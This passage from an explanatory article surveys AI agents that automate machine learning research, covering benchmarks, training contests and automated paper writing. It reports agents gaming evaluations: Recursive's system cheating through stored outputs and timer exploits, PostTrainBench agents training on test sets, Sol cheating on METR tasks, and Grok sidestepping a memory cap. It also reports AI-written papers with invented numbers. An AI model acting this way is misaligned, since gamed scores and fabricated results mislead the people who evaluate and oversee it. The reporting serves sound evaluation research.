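| 8 | Debug | step 7 | Process fewer photographs at once | 0.880 |
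| 9 | Improve | step 8 | Slightly lower learning rate | 0.882 |

The new optimizer in step 6 made the results worse, so step 7 went back to the program from step 5. The simplest strategy that *SpecBench* (2026) tests would have continued from step 6, since it always refines the latest version and returns the last one. However, AIDE won't return to the small network repaired in step 4 while another program scores higher, even though that network may have had more potential than the large one.

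*FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks and found that an agent using simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search did well on tasks where improvements were plentiful, while broader search did well when they were rare. An agent that started with greedy search and broadened it when progress stalled beat all six.

Another approach is to search over explanations of what is going wrong. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, have their agent list the problems that seem to hold a program back, with possible solutions and a confidence b between 0 and 1 for each. It tests the solution with the highest value of

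$$\frac{b}{N+1}$$

where N is the number of times it has already worked on that problem. A solution with confidence 0.8 to a problem it has tackled three times scores 0.2, so it loses to a 0.3 solution for a problem it has never touched. Each result raises or lowers the confidence. On hard tasks the agent reached medal level within five rounds of this, while an earlier code-searching agent typically went through more than 70 variants without getting there consistently.

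### From Kaggle medals to week-long runs

Those medals come from MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark of 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An agent wins a medal if its score on held-out data would have earned one on the human leaderboard. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) found that the best combination at the time, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of competitions.

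By February 2026, the best entries without known leaks on the official *MLE-Bench* leaderboard had reached 61.3%. One entry scored 77.8%, but its makers had declared that it used leaked test labels. In a competition about requests for free pizza, for instance, one data field reveals the answer. The comparison with people is approximate because Kaggle keeps most of its test sets private, so OpenAI had to make new ones from the public training data.

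In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached 78.2% in October, the highest score so far, with six hours per competition. They had noticed that a model's responses were 30–45% shorter in hours three to five of a session than in the first two, while the gains tapered off. So they had two agents from different companies take turns. Each runs a few experiments, then hands its files to the other, which starts with an empty context.

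Most of the progress since 2024 probably came from better models, though in 2025 a better harness still made a visible difference. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* raised the medal rate on the 22 easiest competitions from 39.6% to 47.7% by matching the search strategy to the operators. Li and colleagues tested a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 competitions, where it won medals in 16.7% of attempts with DeepSeek's own harness and 25.0% with the best specialised one. With the newer V4.1, DeepSeek's harness reached 77.1% and the same specialised harness reached 68.8%, despite having four times as much time.

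In November 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared agents with 61 human experts on seven research engineering problems. Given two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The 2024 agents quickly found something that worked but were slow to improve on it. There were exceptions on tasks with clear feedback. Jiang and colleagues note that on a kernel-writing task, AIDE's final solution beat the experts' even when the experts had extra time.

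PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests how well agents can reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers without using the original code. The best agent met 21% of the grading requirements. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours.

Newer tests run for days because tests lasting hours no longer separate the best models from people. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), Prime Intellect gave each of 18 models a server with eight GPUs and no internet access for up to eight or nine days. The task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28. Agents had to reach that loss in as few training steps as possible by changing the optimizer, its settings and the way training starts. They began at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down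 to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record, Claude Opus 5 to 2,920 and GPT-5.5 to 3,234. METR has also moved to longer trials, running six agents on the timed version of the speedrun for up to five days and $10,000 each.

### Improving on work that people had already tuned

Karpathy's program had been carefully tuned for months before an agent worked on it. Fortune (2026) reports that in one two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. In a separate 10.5-hour session described by adlrocha, the loss fell by 2.82%. The largest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The agent also found that one group of parameters had no regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting.

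The start-up Recursive runs the same kind of loop on a larger scale, with many lines of research in parallel and a step that merges the promising ones. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports new records on three benchmarks.

| Target | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|
| NanoChat: lowest loss after five minutes of training on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
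| NanoGPT speedrun: shortest time to a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench: average score of 235 kernels | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first target is Karpathy's autoresearch task, with loss measured in bits per byte. Recursive's solution trains to the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times faster than the previous best, a joint effort by several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive also started the system from a deliberately plain program with a loss of 1.059. The system reduced the loss to 0.9344, slightly better than the joint effort, though the underlying models may have learned some of the community's tricks in training.

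The speedrun gain is under 3%, but the target was hard. According to the company's slides, shown in AI Engineer (2026), humans had already set 83 records, and the initial time to beat was about 45 minutes. On the kernel benchmark, where 0.5 represents optimised PyTorch and 1 the chip's estimated limit, the system closed 18% of the remaining gap.

People at Recursive picked three benchmarks with clear scores, little noise and fast feedback. The system then generated ideas, ran experiments and chose what to do next. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* recounts that the system also tried to cheat on all three benchmarks, for example by storing outputs or exploiting the timer. Recursive responded with stricter and stricter checks.

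AutoSOTA, a system from Tsinghua University and its partners, tries to improve on the results of a published paper (Li, Shao and colleagues, *AutoSOTA*, 2026). It has to find the paper's code and data, get the code to run, measure the baseline again because published figures often fail to replicate, and then beat that baseline. If the last three experiments only adjusted numerical settings, the harness forces the agent to try a structural change. A good redesign often scores badly at first, so the harness allows up to five more rounds for the score to improve before going back to the earlier version.

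AutoSOTA improved on the results of 105 of 125 papers, taking about five hours for each. Li and colleagues began with 2,347 papers that had usable code, tried 745 of them and dropped any whose software would not install or whose experiments took more than four GPU-hours, so the result is not a success rate for AI papers in general. PaperBench differs in that its agents had to write the code themselves.

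The gains are also smaller than the summary suggests. Li and colleagues report an average of nearly 10%, but the 105 gains they list average about 7.5%, and a few very large ones raise that average. Half the gains are below 2.7%, 23 are below 1%, and the smallest is 0.02%.

### False gains from selection

Small gains deserve suspicion, because a search that tries many variants will find some even if none exist. Suppose an agent tests 100 variants that are all exactly as good as the original, and that chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that the best of n variants lands more than x standard deviations above the average is

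$$P(\text{best} > x) = 1 - \Phi(x)^n$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a single normally distributed score falls below x. One variant has a 0.6% chance of landing more than 2.5σ above the average. For the best of 100, the chance is 46%, and its expected lead is about 2.5σ. With 1,000 variants the expected lead grows to 3.2σ, and with 10,000 to almost 3.9σ. An agent that reports only its winner will therefore report an impressive result every time.

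If a change has no real effect but scores well by chance, a keep-or-discard loop adopts it, and real improvements that come later then have to beat that lucky score.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to rerun the winner with new random seeds and discard the score that got it selected. If the variant is no better than the original, its expected lead in the new runs is zero, however many rivals it beat. Averaging k runs also divides the noise by √k. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if eight runs averaged below 3.27859, which is 0.0014 under the target. A recipe that only just reached the target would clear that margin by luck about once in a thousand tries. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs, so the best of 100 single runs of an unchanged recipe would score about 0.003 too low, more than twice the margin. Even under the eight-run rule, if an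 agent submitted 100 different recipes that only just reached the target, there would be a 10% chance that at least one would pass by luck.

How agents handled this noise explained much of the gap between strong and weak models. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was wrong. Stronger models tried borderline changes on three seeds, ran eight only when success seemed likely, and retested failed ideas after the recipe had changed. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, although the instructions already contained an estimate (slightly too high).

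Rerunning an experiment with new seeds doesn't help if the improvement is due to luck in the data. In the plant example, the last improvement came from two photographs out of 1,000, a gain of 0.002, while an accuracy of 0.88 measured on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.01. The program may just happen to do well on those photographs, and if so, it will do well on them again in every rerun. The remedy is to test it on held-out photographs that weren't used during development.

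*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how much agents benefit from being scored on a fixed, hidden split of the data. Agents in earlier systems chose their own splits and scored their own programs, so a program could look better because of a lucky split. AIRA2 fixes the split at the start. Agents train on 80% of the labelled data, a hidden 10% provides the scores that guide the search, and another hidden 10% is used only to pick the final program. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, agents with self-reported scores beat 56.8% of human entrants on average after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so the extra two days didn't help. With the hidden split, they beat 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

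Picking the final program with the scores from the search worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised the validation data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reach a similar conclusion by limiting what the agent learns. After each submission, their agent finds out only whether it has a new best. If N is the number of different sequences of answers it could have received and n the number of validation examples, then with probability 1 − δ the true error of its best model differs from the measured one by at most

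$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The margin of error depends on the logarithm of N, the number of possible feedback sequences, so a long search widens it only slightly. With up to 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences, but 5,000 validation examples are still enough to estimate accuracy to within 4.7 percentage points. Agents given this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

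That reassurance depends on the instructions the agents are given. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what, that score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

The last check is a scaling test. The 20 autoresearch changes still helped in a larger model, though that model was also small.

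AutoSOTA's safeguards guard more against cheating than against lucky results. Seven rules forbid the agents from doing things such as altering the evaluation script, training on test data, or reporting the best of several runs as the average. The rules don't require gains to be confirmed on a fresh test set or with new seeds, so some of the 23 gains below 1% may well be noise. Li and colleagues attribute the 20 failures to rule violations that the supervising agent didn't catch or prevent, although they also define a failure as a paper on which the system found no improvement.

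### Tuning, recombination and new algorithms

The limit on real gains depends on the type of change that produces them. Tuning changes numbers in an existing program, such as the batch size. Recombination combines known techniques that nobody had yet used together in that program. A new algorithm contains a step that isn't in the literature.

The overnight autoresearch gains came mostly from tuning, plus one standard technique that people had forgotten to apply. Recursive's NanoChat result came largely from recombining existing techniques, with changes to the architecture, attention, optimizer, schedules and compiler settings all contributing. The change most likely to be new is a richer memory for the most recent text. It produced one of the largest gains, though the starting program already had a simpler version.

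Li and colleagues classify 64 of the AutoSOTA results as algorithmic innovation, with an average gain of 8.8%, and 41 as parameter tuning, with an average gain of 5.7%. But the first category includes swapping one known component for another, and their showcase examples vary in how innovative they are. In a system for speeding up text generation, most of the 13% gain came from deleting a faulty line of code. In a program that predicts how mutations affect protein binding, the agent raised the correlation with measured values from 0.49 to 0.57 by blending in predictions from an older physics-based tool, which were already in the repository. In a study of moral values in language, the agent replaced one step of a calculation with six and set a separate number for each, which is partly a redesign and partly tuning. This work is useful, and finding a bug that the original researchers missed is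 worth more than many new ideas, but it is still some way from inventing a method.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) had already shown in May that agents can make progress through persistence. Two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, used 14,000 GPU-hours and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In the larger trial in August, none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost every model found the same winning ideas. Experiments by Bertran and colleagues also suggest that agents rely on known ideas. The researchers had one agent develop a language-model training recipe with about 30 unusual choices, compressed it to 16 tokens of shorthand, and gave that to fresh agents that had seen none of the work. The fresh agents matched the original result, which is only possible if the ingredients already have names that another model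 recognises.

If agents can only combine published techniques, their gains will shrink as they run out of combinations, and people will have to supply new techniques. Prime Intellect isn't sure that agents are limited in this way, because a speedrun with a fixed model and a fixed target leaves little room for a new idea to help. In its one small experiment on the question, models without access to research papers were a little more creative than models that could look them up, which is slightly encouraging.

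## Training a complete model

An agent succeeds at a speedrun by improving a single score. A complete assistant has to answer questions, write code, follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and stop when it has finished. Training that improves one of these abilities can damage another, so whoever builds the model has to decide what to give up.

They also have to choose the data and the order of the training stages. During training, the computer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and someone has to pick one to release. The last checkpoint isn't always the best, and different checkpoints may score highest on different tests. All this has to fit into a fixed budget, often on a shared cluster where a job can wait more than a day to start.

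### One benchmark at a time

*PostTrainBench* (2026) makes the job easier by specifying the benchmark that the model should do well on. An agent receives that benchmark, a small base model (one that has only been pre-trained), one H100 GPU and ten hours. It can choose the data, training method and settings. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained. Some agents cheated by training on the test set or downloading a finished model.

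Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, starting from the Qwen3-4B base model, trained models that averaged 36.5% across seven benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Sol's models scored higher than the official version at calling software functions (93.5% to 84%) but much lower on difficult chat prompts (13.6% to 49.2%). The comparison favors the agent because it trains a separate model for each benchmark, while the official version is a single model tested on all seven.

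The harness also affects scores here. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several teams have raised scores by adding structure to the agent's work, such as a tree of alternative datasets. *RSI-Master* (2026) reports 54.5% for a harness of this kind and 43.3% for Codex, OpenAI's general coding harness. These figures aren't comparable with those in *TrainExplorer*, because the untrained base model averages 28.1% in one paper and 4.5% in the other.

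### Do agents change how a model learns?

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench just by finding better data. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI4AI-Bench* whether agents can improve the training algorithm itself, meaning the error it tries to reduce and the rule it uses to update the model. They argue that this matters more for self-improvement than speeding up kernels, because a better algorithm benefits every later training run, while the chip limits how fast a kernel can run.

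Their benchmark has ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite anything except the evaluation, and it can test its ideas on a quick proxy measure. The harness then runs the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the resulting model. The repository's original algorithm gets 0.1 and a perfect result gets 1. If the original result is $x_b$ and the perfect result is $x^*$, a better result $x$ scores

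$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{x - x_b}{x^* - x_b}$$

For example, if the original algorithm produces a model that solves 20% of coding problems and the agent's version solves 36%, the agent has closed a fifth of the gap and scores 0.28.

Six AI systems made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 came first with 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 of the attempts, the agent's version did worse than the original. But the scale is harsh because a perfect result on some tasks would require predicting text without any error, which no model can do.

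Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like training time, settings or model capacity. The other 122 changed the procedure and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Chi and colleagues count some changes to the training data among the 122, so fewer may have changed the algorithm itself. The share that changed the procedure rose from 8% when agents were set to the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest. Agents that reason for longer probably do the rest of the work better too, so the higher average doesn't prove that the algorithmic changes caused the gains.

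### RSI Arena

The closest public test to the real job took place from 29 September to 5 October 2026. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten frontier models each turn the same base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, into a general assistant. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The contest lasted 144 hours, though two agents joined about two days late. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose all the data, wrote all the training code and nominated the final checkpoints. They knew that hidden tests and human voters would judge the results, but they had no target benchmark.

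The 20 benchmarks covered capability (16) and safety (4). Nvidia's own post-trained version of the same base model served as the human-made comparison. On each benchmark, an agent's progress is the share of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's version that it closed:

$$\text{progress} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent's model} - \text{base model}}{\text{Nvidia's version} - \text{base model}}$$

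The table gives the median over the 12 capability benchmarks on which Nvidia's version led the base model by more than ten points. The human ratings come from 795 blind votes between pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, because the longer answer won 72% of the time. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of votes between the two when their answers are similar in length and formatting.

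| Agent | Last training step | GPU-hours used | Median progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Preferences | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | Preferences | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preferences | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | Preferences | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Examples | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | Preferences | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preferences | 19 | 41% | 981 |
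| Muse Spark 1.3 | Examples | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | Examples | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Examples | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| *Nvidia's version* | | | 100% | 1,094 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant, and voters rated Astra's on a par with Nvidia's. However, Nvidia's ran with its reasoning mode off, and it led by 1,182 to 1,161 without the adjustment for style. It also stayed ahead on most of the 12 benchmarks, and only 10 of the agents' 120 scores beat Nvidia's.

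The agents used similar training methods. All ten started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and most often used a public dataset called Tülu 3. Six then trained their models on preferences, which are pairs of answers marked better and worse. The four that used only supervised fine-tuning ranked fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth in the vote. Some agents also made their own data, such as GLM-5.3, which generated answers to 14,949 mathematics problems and kept the correct ones.

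The recipes were probably so alike because the agents had the same base model, budget and harness, and could download the same public data. Training on examples and then on preferences is also the standard published method, which was probably in the training data of all the agents. Huang and colleagues don't test these explanations.

More compute didn't lead to better models. Gemini stopped after 12 hours, when its model had answered 59 of the 60 questions on Gemini's own test, and still finished above two agents that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. Astra chose the checkpoint it would submit at hour 43, then kept training for days without replacing it. The agents chose between checkpoints using tests they had written themselves, some with as few as eight prompts.

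Muse's model shows how goals can conflict. It was trained on long reasoning examples and scored 66.7% on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 21.7% for Nvidia's version. But in conversation it sometimes used its whole token limit on reasoning, and it ranked eighth in the voting. The instructions didn't mention safety, and three of the ten models gave more harmful help than the base model on StrongREJECT, a test of how models respond to dangerous requests.

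### Where the agents' time went

The agents spent much of their time getting training to run at all. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours trying to fix memory errors, running 39 test jobs, then wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times as fast. One of Kimi's jobs waited in the queue for almost 31 hours. Step couldn't nominate its best checkpoint because only checkpoints from completed jobs were eligible, and Step had cancelled the job that produced it.

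The base model had never learned to use the special token that ends an answer, so every agent had to train its model to stop. MiMo wrote that token in one of its commands, which cut off MiMo's response. Some models that did stop still lost marks for formatting. Step's model left out the required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers to a set of science questions and scored 2.3%.

People had to step in once, when GPUs were standing idle while jobs waited because agents were reserving large amounts of system memory, which carried no penalty. In one case, four of MiniMax's jobs made four other GPUs on the same machine unusable and blocked one of GLM's jobs. The organisers capped memory at 64 GB per GPU. One minute later, Grok got around the cap by changing its test jobs from one GPU with 80 GB of memory to two GPUs with 120 GB, which tied up a second GPU.

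### Improving a model with users' votes

In the second stage, from 10 to 13 October, each agent had 72 hours and 500 GPU-hours to improve its own model. It also received between 213 and 276 conversations from the first stage, with its model's answers, a rival's answers and the votes.

Eight of the ten models gained on Nvidia's version in the adjusted human ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. DeepSeek's model gained the most, going from 207 points behind to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Step's model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length, and Astra's wrote shorter answers and stayed level with Nvidia's, so one agent oversimplified when it concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes.

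The median change in benchmark scores was only two percentage points of the gap, but Astra's model rose from 76% to 87%. MiniMax's model gained 68 points with voters but fell from 57% to 39% on the benchmarks, largely because many of its answers no longer ended in the required format. Its StrongREJECT score, which measures harmful help, also rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

Nvidia's version was still ahead without the style adjustment, and in a short extra round it won 39 of 65 comparisons with Astra's model and lost 18. The experiment can't show how much the feedback helped, because every agent also had three more days of training and no agent worked without the votes. Each agent also ran only once. The agents trained a smaller, separate model that did none of the later research, although the experiment's name refers to recursive self-improvement.

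### OpenAI's RSI Index

OpenAI introduced a combined score for AI research tasks with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the RSI Index and results on four tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| Writing kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 61.1% | 29.3% |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 9.7% | 2.7% |
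| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 41.7% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains the tests. The first test includes 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The third test's score is the share of training time saved, which is 72.4% for the best human solution. PostTrainBench Lite allows five hours and gives full marks for matching the official post-trained model. The system card also describes a fifth test, a revised MLE-Bench.

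OpenAI hasn't published the formula for the index. Sol's four listed scores average 47.3%, so the index must include something else or weight the tests unequally. It can't be a plain average of all five tests, because the smaller model Luna would then need 105 on the revised MLE-Bench, which has a maximum of 100. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improvement, points out that the full set of tasks is also unpublished, and that 57.9% is therefore neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close recursive self-improvement is.

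OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, but the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leave out the index, so the public record doesn't yet show a trend beyond GPT-5.6.

OpenAI judged that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR (2026) concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D, though METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI because Sol had cheated on many of METR's own tasks.

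Sol has nevertheless done some of this work on a real product at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt to find the right training settings, choose GPUs, start the run and check that it was working. OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model. Liu estimated that this would have taken two researchers about two more weeks.

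### Runs too expensive to repeat

None of these tests includes full-scale pre-training. A PostTrainBench run takes ten GPU-hours and an agent in RSI Arena had 1,000, while a large pre-training run takes hundreds of thousands. OpenAI says that its small-model training test doesn't show an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". In RSI Arena, people maintained the cluster that the agents used, and when a storage fault stopped work in the second stage, the organisers gave the agents back the lost GPU time. The tests don't show whether an agent could keep thousands of chips working for months, or decide when to stop a run that is too expensive to repeat.

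*No Second Run* (2026), from the Chinese groups SII and Xinxu AI, describes how agents helped a new team train a model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. The team first made two pilot runs, which it stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Agents couldn't try out ideas by repeating the main run, so they mostly looked for faults in the code, settings and data.

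One fault involved the model's experts, the specialised parts that each handle some of the tokens. If a few experts get most of the tokens, the others learn little, so training includes a penalty for uneven use. In the second pilot, the overall balance looked normal, but agents found that layers 15 and 18 were badly unbalanced. They searched more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings and traced the problem to a change in the penalty and its interaction with the optimizer.

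The team weakened the penalty, lowered the learning rate and changed the optimizer for the part that assigns tokens to experts. After 3 trillion tokens, the imbalance in layer 15 was about 5 in the main run, compared with more than 14 in the pilot. The fix was only partial, because the imbalance later rose sharply. The team couldn't tell which changes had helped because it had made several at once.

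Agents traced bad data in a similar way. When someone asked a pilot model for a dinner recommendation, it started writing a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. Agents searched 1,053 sets of training data for the pattern and found a collection full of such questions. People decided which problems to investigate first and approved every fix to the data.

The team resolved five faults in about a month, and estimates from experience that this kind of work can otherwise take months. One fault changed the order of the training data when training resumed with a different number of parallel copies of the model, as it might after a hardware failure.

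The hardest decisions were when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the model's average benchmark score stayed near 61, which suggested that training had stalled. But when the team gave each checkpoint the same short round of fine-tuning, the average score rose from 65.3 at 4.1 trillion tokens to 66.8 at 7 trillion. Fine-tuning also changed how the 13 checkpoints ranked, moving the first to third and the sixth to first. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, a team that relied only on scores from before fine-tuning might have ended the run while the model was improving.

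## Taking an open question to a finished study

An open research question leaves more undecided than a model training project, where the team at least knows what it is trying to build. Someone who asks whether a language model's persona can be controlled has to decide what would count as control, which experiments could show it, and when the evidence is good enough to publish. A harness can't score most of these decisions.

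### The AI Scientist, from idea to paper

The best-known system that attempts the whole job is The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI and university researchers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version, which modified human-written code templates and could produce hundreds of medium-quality papers in a week. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) describes a version that writes its own code from scratch and runs on models from 2024 and 2025.

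The user supplies a broad topic, and a model writes proposals that each include a problem, a method, an expected result and a plan of experiments. One proposal concerned the trouble neural networks have with new combinations of familiar parts. Its proposed method was to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the network's internal representations strayed from an expected structure.

The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It revises its proposals based on what it finds and drops any that are too close to existing work.

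The experiments run in four stages, each with its own tree search, much like AIDE's. The system first gets a basic prototype to run, then tunes its settings until training is stable on at least two datasets. In the third stage it runs the main experiments. In the last it runs ablations, removing or varying one component at a time to find out how much each contributes. No experiment may take more than an hour. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising program as the starting point for the next.

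To analyse the results, the system draws plots and shows them to a model that can read images. If that model finds a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system marks the experiment as faulty and may try to repair it. It also repeats some experiments with new random seeds to calculate averages and standard deviations.

The system writes the paper from its notes and plots. It searches for related work in 20 rounds and has to justify each citation in writing. The whole process takes from several hours to about 15 hours. An automated reviewer then reads the finished PDF and scores it under the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It writes five independent reviews, and another call to the model combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

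### How well the automated reviewer judges papers

Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, on papers people had written. Conferences reject most submissions, so a reviewer that rejected everything would be right most of the time. The main measure is therefore balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of accepted papers it accepts} + \text{share of rejected papers it rejects}\right)$$

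The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training. Rejecting every paper would score 50% on this measure.

The human comparison comes from 2021, when NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the counts in a longer version of the *Nature* paper with the same title. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first accepted, and rejected 462 of the 558 that the first rejected. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 65% (the paper's own figure is 66%), so the automated reviewer's decisions match a conference's about as well as a second committee's do. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of papers come from different conferences.

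The totals are similar, but the automated reviewer leans toward accepting papers and the human committee toward rejecting them. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, while the second human committee accepted only 17% of those the first had rejected. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and ten deserve acceptance. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about eight of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, while a human committee would accept about five good ones and 15 bad ones. Leniency is a serious fault in a reviewer of AI-written papers because most of them are weak. Lu and colleagues also rely on this reviewer for their finding that newer models write better papers.

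### One workshop paper out of three

The team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The workshop was about the limits of deep learning and welcomed negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

The paper on combinations of familiar parts, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The other two papers fell short of the threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers met the main-conference standard. The automated reviewer also rejected all three by that standard. After the team adjusted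 the automated reviewer's instructions to a workshop's standard, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had scored above the threshold.

People chose the papers but did not edit them. According to Yamada and colleagues, the successful paper came from one of 25 ideas, one of eight attempts at the experiments and one of 24 write-ups. Among other things, people checked whether the code tested the stated idea. Lu and colleagues point out that the same paper would have existed without this filtering, alongside many worse ones. But somebody would still have had to find it, and a reviewer that passes half of all rejected papers would not help much with that.

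### Fabricated results and misjudged novelty

Automated systems often write up work that has gone wrong. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found weak literature reviews and frequent experimental failures. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites one such evaluation in which five of twelve experiments failed to run and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

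Readers of the finished paper are unlikely to notice. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes another study, in which audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, barely better than guessing. Audits that could also use the records of the work were right 81.5% of the time. The AI Scientist's reviewer sees only the manuscript. In one test of deliberate fraud, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on the set-up.

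Some false results come from accidental coding errors. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-assisted research, describes a test in which models implemented new methods from machine learning papers. The best model got 37.3% of the 212 tasks right. In 58.6% of the errors, the code ran but carried out the wrong algorithm. Such code produces a believable number with no error message, even though the intended method was never tested. The models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones write much better code, but this type of error remains hard to catch. The survey also describes a writing tool whose first choice of citation was correct only 40.1% of the time.

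Novelty is hard to judge before anyone has done the work. In a study with more than 100 researchers, reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from experts, but that advantage disappeared when people carried out the ideas. Kong and colleagues find that models acting as judges also overrate ideas that sound new but later have little impact, and tend to be too optimistic about flawed proposals.

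### The shadow evaluation

Blind reviewers can tell little in a few hours about whether an AI system can do research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public. The people who wrote that paper then graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

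The sample was two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The research question in one was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. In the other, it was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, differ from the data it had learned from. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU credits, its own computer and web access.

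| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
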